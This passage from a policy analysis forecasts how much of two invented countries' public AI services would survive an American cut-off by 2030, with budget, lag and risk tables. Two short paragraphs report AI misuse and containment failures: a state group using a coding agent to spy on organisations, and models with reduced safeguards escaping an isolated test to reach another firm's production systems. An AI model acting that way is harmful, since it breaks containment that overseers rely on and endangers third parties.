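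The case for concentration is stronger on monitoring. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using Anthropic's hosted service. Moonshot could not monitor a group in the same way if that group ran Kimi K3 on its own servers.

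However, monitoring did not stop that group from breaking into a few of its targets, and monitoring becomes less useful as open models improve. Import AI (2026) quotes a warning from UK AISI that defenders have only a short time before today's frontier cyber abilities may be available without the same safeguards. Monitoring also lets a foreign company inspect a government's requests, which may be unacceptable when they contain tax or health records.

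Large developers can cause harm themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test the company believed was isolated, had reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment by people rather than machines acting on their own, and point out that any organisation can practise good containment without owning a frontier model. Such incidents count against relying on a few companies' good judgement, but they don't show that hundreds of less experienced operators would do better.

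The last disagreement is about consent. Nigerians have no vote on who runs OpenAI or on Californian law. Stanford FSI reports that debates about AI sovereignty in many middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependence and economic control and pay little attention to shared catastrophic risks. Rules written mainly to prevent catastrophes may therefore neglect harms that those countries consider more urgent, such as lost jobs. Defenders of the large providers can point to Indonesia and Malaysia as evidence that governments have a say. But that evidence so far comes from upper-middle-income countries and one company, so it is a weak basis for predicting what a poorer country such as Togo could achieve.

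Much of the dispute depends on who would suffer the harm. A cyberattack can hurt people in many countries, so they all benefit when a provider catches the attacker, even if they had no say in the provider's rules. A wrong crisis hotline number or an unlawful image mostly hurts people in one place, where local officials are better able than the provider to notice the harm and decide the rule.

Attackers can already download Kimi K3, so a Kenyan tax authority that installs it gives them almost nothing new. This weakens the main safety objection to running open models in government. But the authority becomes responsible for its own users' safety, and if it skips testing and filters to save money, they will be less safe than they were with the foreign provider.

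## Combining the estimates into a country forecast

A forecast for a whole country needs a date, a budget and a workload. The date here is 31 December 2030, and the question is how much would keep running if every American hosted model and cloud service stopped. The calculation has six steps:

1. Work out what it would cost to answer all of the country's AI requests for a year.
2. Split the budget between training, adaptation, the country's own servers and hosted access.
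3. Estimate what share of the requests those servers could handle by the date, allowing for late and cancelled projects.
4. Estimate the lag of the model on the servers, and the share of its answers that would be acceptable.
5. Multiply the shares from steps 3 and 4 to get the fallback share, in a low, a middle and a high case.
6. List the events that could cut access, with a chance, a length and a replacement time for each.

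Step 5 assumes that nobody can tell beforehand which requests the local model will get wrong. If officials can identify those requests in advance, as the invented tax authority did, the fallback share is the lower of the two figures instead.

### Two countries, three plans each

The richer invented country is upper-middle-income, with 200 million people and $300 million a year to spend. By 2030, 40 million of them use public AI services every day, each sending 10 requests and getting 1,000-token replies. The poorer country is lower-middle-income, with 50 million people, $15 million a year and 3 million daily users. The richer country's services write

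40 million × 10 × 1,000 × 365 = 146 trillion tokens a year.

At $1 per million tokens, answering every request costs $146 million a year in the richer country and $11 million in the poorer one. The $1 is a rough average for both hosted access and a country's own servers, including filters and safety staff. Using one price for both options prevents small cost differences from determining the result of the comparison.

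| Country and plan ($ million a year) | Training from scratch | Adaptation, data and tests | Own servers | Hosted access | Requests the servers could handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, domestic model | 154 | 0 | 80 | 66 | 55% |
| Richer, adaptation and inference | 0 | 60 | 175 | 65 | 120% |
| Richer, hosted access | 0 | 21 | 29 | 250 | 20% |
| Poorer, domestic model | 8.0 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 30% |
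| Poorer, adaptation and inference | 0 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Poorer, hosted access | 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 20% |

The richer country's hosted plan provides more than the country needs in an ordinary year, because it also covers a second supplier and guaranteed capacity. The poorer country's domestic plan leaves only $7 million for answering requests, so more than a third go unanswered every year, even when no provider cuts off access.

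Some of the planned servers will probably not be working on the forecast date. The middle case assumes 80% will be working in the richer country and 70% in the poorer one. The low case assumes 50% and 40%, and the high case assumes all of them. Even rich governments can fall well short of their announcements. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the European Union announced a €20 billion ambition for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, then opened a tender in July 2026 with at most €10 billion of public money.

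For the quality of the answers, suppose four-fifths of requests are routine and the local model handles 90% of those acceptably. For the harder fifth, the figure starts at 80% and falls by 20 points for each year of lag. All of these figures are assumptions. The acceptable share is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2 × lag in years) = 0.88 − 0.04 × lag.

An adapted open-weight model that is 15 months behind gets 83%. To estimate the domestic model's lag, suppose a frontier run costs $500 million now and the cost grows 3.5-fold each year. It would then cost $1.75 billion in late 2027, within the projected range of $1 billion to $3 billion that Woodward and Rogoyski report, and about $21 billion by the start of 2030. By the lag formula, a model from a $40 million domestic run at the start of 2030 would be 2.4 years behind. It would be 3.4 years behind by the end of that year, so it gets 74%.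 The hosted plan's backup, an open model with little local adaptation, gets 75%. The poorer country's figures are lower because its languages have less training text.

| Country and plan | Acceptable answers (low, middle, high) | Fallback share (low, middle, high) | Lag of the local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, domestic model | 65%, 74%, 85% | 18%, 33%, 47% | 2 to 4 years |
| Richer, adaptation and inference | 70%, 83%, 90% | 42%, 80%, 90% | 1 to 2 years |
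| Richer, hosted access | 60%, 75%, 85% | 6%, 12%, 17% | 1 to 2 years, once access stops |
| Poorer, domestic model | 40%, 55%, 70% | 5%, 12%, 21% | 3 to 5 years |
| Poorer, adaptation and inference | 55%, 70%, 80% | 18%, 39%, 64% | 1 to 2.5 years |
| Poorer, hosted access | 40%, 55%, 70% | 3%, 8%, 14% | 1 to 2.5 years, once access stops |

For example, the middle figure is 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.83 = 80% for the richer country's adaptation plan and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.70 = 39% for the poorer country's. Delivery and quality rise or fall together in these cases because engineers who install the servers late often have no time to test the model.

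If the low, middle and high cases have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the richer country's adaptation plan has a 75% chance of keeping at least half its requests running, and the poorer country's has a 25% chance. The other four plans stay below half even in their high cases.

The domestic plan does badly because training takes money from servers. Halving the richer country's training budget would add about three months to the lag and lower quality by one point. Spending the $77 million on servers instead would raise the fallback share from 33% to about 63%. Under Singh and Sengupta's budgeting rule, the country should therefore move money from training to servers.

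The domestic plan would not beat the adaptation plan by 2030 even if developers stopped publishing weights. If the last good open model came out in January 2028, it would be about 3.5 years behind the frontier at the end of 2030, roughly level with the domestic model. The adaptation plan's fallback share would fall from 80% to 71%. After 2030 the domestic model would begin to surpass the open one, which is a reason to keep a small training team but not to spend half the budget on one.

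The fallback share doesn't measure the capacity to train, adapt or align models, which the domestic plan builds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that a country doesn't gain this capacity by being able to run somebody else's model cheaply. The hosted plan builds the least of it, since its engineers mostly learn to use a foreign interface.

### When one dispute cuts everything

The next table applies the withdrawal estimates to the four years to the end of 2030.

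| Event | Chance, richer country | Chance, poorer country | Length | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another worldwide withdrawal of one company's newest models | 66% | 66% | Weeks | Days, with a second supplier |
| A dispute in which Washington stops models, cloud and new chips | 1.9% | 0.6% | One year (assumed) | Weeks with a tested Chinese supplier, otherwise the whole dispute |
| A government ban on publishing strong open weights | 32% (a placeholder) | 32% (a placeholder) | Lasting | None needed for stored models, but their lag grows |

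The dispute figures mix two groups of countries. Extending the earlier rates to four years gives a risk of about 8.8% for a country in a serious quarrel with Washington and 0.2% for any other. Suppose the richer country has a one-in-five chance of such a quarrel, because it is large and has its own foreign policy, and the poorer country has a one-in-twenty chance. Then the richer country's risk is

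0.2 × 8.8% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 1.9%,

and the same sum gives 0.6% for the poorer one.

The dispute has a single row because one decision would stop all three services. Brookings expects that if middle powers built independent capacity together, Washington could respond in the same dispute by putting conditions on chip licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts and using security ties as pressure. A forecaster who treats interruptions to each layer as independent will badly misestimate the replacement time.

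The richer country's hosted plan has a fallback share of 12%, so the country would lose 88% of its service if it lost its models. If the risks were independent, it could almost certainly rent other American servers within two weeks. Losing 88% of service for 14 days is equivalent to losing about 12 full days. In a real dispute, the country couldn't rent any American servers, and over a year it would lose the equivalent of 321 days, 26 times the estimate that assumes independence.

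Delivery of chips on order is also correlated with the dispute. If the dispute began when only half the planned servers had arrived, the rest would not come, and the richer country's adaptation plan would have a fallback share of 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.83 = 50% instead of 80%.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise using at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, plus an open-weight fallback. A tested contract with a Chinese provider would shorten the outage, but it could also make the dispute more likely. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, about Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative. The draft said that joining Pax Silica is incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter's immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined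 as well as Pax Silica. The department may never have sent the letter, but a forecaster should still raise the chance of a dispute slightly for a country that moves important systems to a Chinese supplier.

Expected values alone give only a weak case for paying for a fallback. In a dispute, the richer country's adaptation plan would save 68% of a year's service compared with hosted access. A dispute has a 1.9% chance of happening, so the expected gain is about 4.7 days over four years. The plan also sends 55% of ordinary requests to the local model. If that model gave acceptable answers even 0.6 percentage points less often than the hosted one, the extra daily failures would cancel the gain. In the poorer country, a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points would cancel it.

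A year without tax, hospital and benefit systems does far more harm than the same number of bad answers spread over four years, so the average is the wrong test for essential services, though it is a fair one for everything else. The adaptation plan is therefore easiest to defend where the local model already matches the hosted one, as in translation into neglected languages, or where the servers are cheaper anyway.

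The finished forecast for the richer country's adaptation plan would be a 98% chance of no broad American cut-off by the end of 2030. If a cut-off came at that date, there would be a 25% chance that about 42% of requests keep running, a 50% chance that about 80% do, and a 25% chance that about 90% do.

### The inputs that matter most

Demand affects the fallback share more than anything about the model does. If people send twice as many requests as expected, the middle case's fallback share falls from 80% to 40% in the richer country and from 39% to 20% in the poorer one. Late server delivery has the next largest effect. With the low case's delivery and the middle case's quality, the shares fall to 50% and 22%.

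An extra year of lag lowers the forecast by only four points for the richer country and two for the poorer one. These figures assume that a fifth of the work is hard. If half of it were, the same delay would lower the richer country's forecast by about 10 points. A government planning to use AI mainly for software and security should therefore give lag much more weight than one planning a helpline.

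The chance of a dispute has no effect on the fallback share. It decides how much the share is worth.

### Published outlooks

Several organisations have published outlooks for countries in this position. They rarely attach probabilities, but some of their claims can be turned into questions.

Carnegie's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) bases four scenarios on the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap ones. Fast progress with a large gap gives "Chokepoint World", in which the United States can restrict the best models and has reason to. The other three are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The paper acknowledges that the two variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute could produce both fast progress and a lead that others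 can't copy.

A forecaster could call progress fast if the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by more than 14 points a year, and call the premium large if the best open model is more than 12 months behind the frontier. In early 2026, open models were an estimated four to seven months behind, so by this threshold the world was not in Chokepoint World.

The three authors' advice is harder for poorer countries to follow. They consider leverage at a chokepoint in the supply chain valuable in almost every scenario, but few poorer countries have any. Minerals are the main exception. In 2025, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda and Nigeria together mined about 84% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors inside advanced chips, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Mining shares don't show how easily buyers could find a substitute, or whether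 the three governments would act together.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) draws a similar grid for Europe, but its variables are whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to make them. In its "Brent Crude AI" future, AI is as interchangeable as oil, but only giant companies can afford to produce it. A country could then easily replace hosted access if a company withdrew it, though not if a government blocked it, and a domestic model would be a poor purchase.

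**Chatham House's approaches** are strategies rather than predictions. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four:

- *Specialise* in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does with chip-printing machines. This assumes that a government can guess which parts will matter in the 2030s and pay for one or two of them.
- *Align* with the United States or China in return for access. This suits countries with security threats or little technical capacity, and assumes that the patron stays willing.
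- *Share* computing, research and bargaining with other countries. This assumes common threats and enough trust to enforce the deal.
- *Hedge* by combining several foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity. This needs skilled buyers and engineers, and Chatham House names Singapore and Japan, both high-income, as good candidates.

The richer invented country's adaptation plan is a form of hedging, and hosted access on negotiated terms is alignment. The poorer country would struggle to hedge alone with $15 million a year, so sharing a regional centre is probably its best way to raise the 39%. Chatham House's one firm prediction is that the EU will not become a frontier AI leader. A suitable test is whether any EU company's model scores within 10 points of the top model on Epoch AI's index on 31 December 2030.

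**Woodward and Rogoyski** list four kinds of independence that a state without frontier capability can still get. Their costs are the most useful of these outlooks for a budget, and the last two columns below compare them with the invented budgets.

| Form of independence | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses | Richer country ($300 million a year) | Poorer country ($15 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
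| Domestic inference for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of foreign models | Up to about a year's budget | One to many years' budget |
| Control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data | Affordable | Affordable |
| A fine-tuned national model | Single-digit millions per model | Neglect of local needs | Affordable every year | Affordable every year or two |
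| Testing models and training people to run them | Tens of millions a year | Being unable to judge or use AI | Affordable | More than the whole budget |

Woodward and Rogoyski present these figures as orders of magnitude and don't say how many years the inference figure covers. The poorer country could buy a cluster for its 3 million users for much less than "low hundreds of millions". But it could not afford a testing institute on the scale they have in mind, so it would have to borrow most of its tests from neighbours or larger institutes.

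Their central claim is that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability, and they expect the gap in training to widen. A model from any other country that came within three months of the frontier on Epoch AI's index would be strong evidence against their view.

Chavez's projection is the only one of these outlooks with a number and a date. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026), who co-wrote the CNAS index, counted one new national project built on Alibaba's Qwen in each quarter of 2025. If that pace held and the total number of new projects didn't rise dramatically, Chinese open weights could account for roughly one in four new national models by the end of 2027.

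Four projects a year are a quarter of the total only if there are about 16 new projects a year. Chavez counted 50 model projects in January 2026, and the index had about 63 by August. If the counts are comparable, that is about 22 new projects a year, and four would be 18% of them. The projection also assumes that Alibaba keeps publishing weights, but Chavez notes signs that it may not.

Developers can also switch base models. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, reports that Sunbird AI, which built Uganda's Sunflower on Qwen 3, has used Google's Gemma for newer work because the small versions need less computing, fit on phones and handle speech. Munga also cites more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, against 83,000 for Google's models. These counts show Qwen's popularity with developers, but they don't measure how many national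 projects use it. A forecaster might give a 35% chance that at least a quarter of the model projects CNAS adds in 2027 are built on a Chinese model.

**The World Bank's outlook** is the one written for countries like the two invented ones. It recommends that they adopt existing tools, then adapt them, and only later try to advance the technology. It also warns that this may become harder, because the open share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. The World Bank's chart shows 45% in 2022, 50% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, which is not the steady decline it describes. A forecast of 30% to 45% for 2027 would fit those figures better than a straight line downwards. The share also counts every notable model equally, so a country that needs one good open model a year could do well even if the share fell further.

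### Common errors

Each of the errors below would change the forecast for the poorer country's adaptation plan, or the choice of plan.

| Error | How it shows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting announcements as capacity | The evidence is a signing ceremony, with no list of current users | Fallback share of 56%, not 39% |
| Pricing one training run | The budget ends on the day the model is finished | A domestic model looks affordable |
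| Treating a local data centre as independence | The forecast names the city but not the operator | 39%, when the answer could be zero |
| Using an old benchmark gap | The lag has no date or model attached | About 3 points too high overall, and 25 points on hard requests |
| Copying a rich country's results | All the examples come from places like Singapore and Switzerland | 53%, not 39% |

Answering requests in the poorer country costs $11 million every year, whoever trained the model. The training-run error is easy to make because the H100 estimates by Malagon and colleagues are all below that country's budget for one year.

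The opposite of the data-centre error is to give no credit to any server with foreign chips. The 39% stands if the country's own staff run the servers and can do so without the vendor, but it falls to zero in a dispute if an American company runs them.

The 53% in the last row comes from giving the poorer country the same delivery rate and answer quality as the richer one. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists reasons to doubt that they would be the same: weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions. Any of these can delay a server or make an answer worse, even without any action by a foreign government.

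### Indicators that should move the forecast

The table shows how far each piece of news should move the middle fallback share of the adaptation plans.

| Indicator | Size of the change | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that pass a load test | 10% more of the planned number | Up 10 points | Up 6 points |
| Answers that native speakers accept | 10 points more | Up 10 points | Up 6 points |
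| Requests in the server logs | 10% above the forecast | Down 7 points | Down 4 points |
| Lag of the open model in use | 12 months longer | Down 4 points | Down 2 points |

The first row no longer affects the forecast once the servers can handle every request. A new data-centre announcement should barely change the forecast until a supplier has delivered the chips. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all went a year without publishing a leading model's weights, a forecaster should add up to 12 months to the lag.

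The estimated chance of another worldwide withdrawal within three years is 59%. A second withdrawal by mid-2027 would raise that estimate to about 74%, and a full year without one would lower it to about 52%. A serious dispute between a single country and Washington, such as sanctions on a ministry or a large state company, would change that country's forecast far more than any worldwide order. It would raise the poorer country's four-year risk of losing everything from 0.6% to about 9%.

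If a country has a contract with a supplier outside the United States, the forecaster should shorten the estimated replacement time only after officials have moved real work to that supplier and back. A full drill is better evidence. If the poorer country switched off its American services for three days and 30% of requests got acceptable answers, the forecaster should replace the earlier estimate with 30% and adjust it only for expected changes in servers, users and models by 2030.
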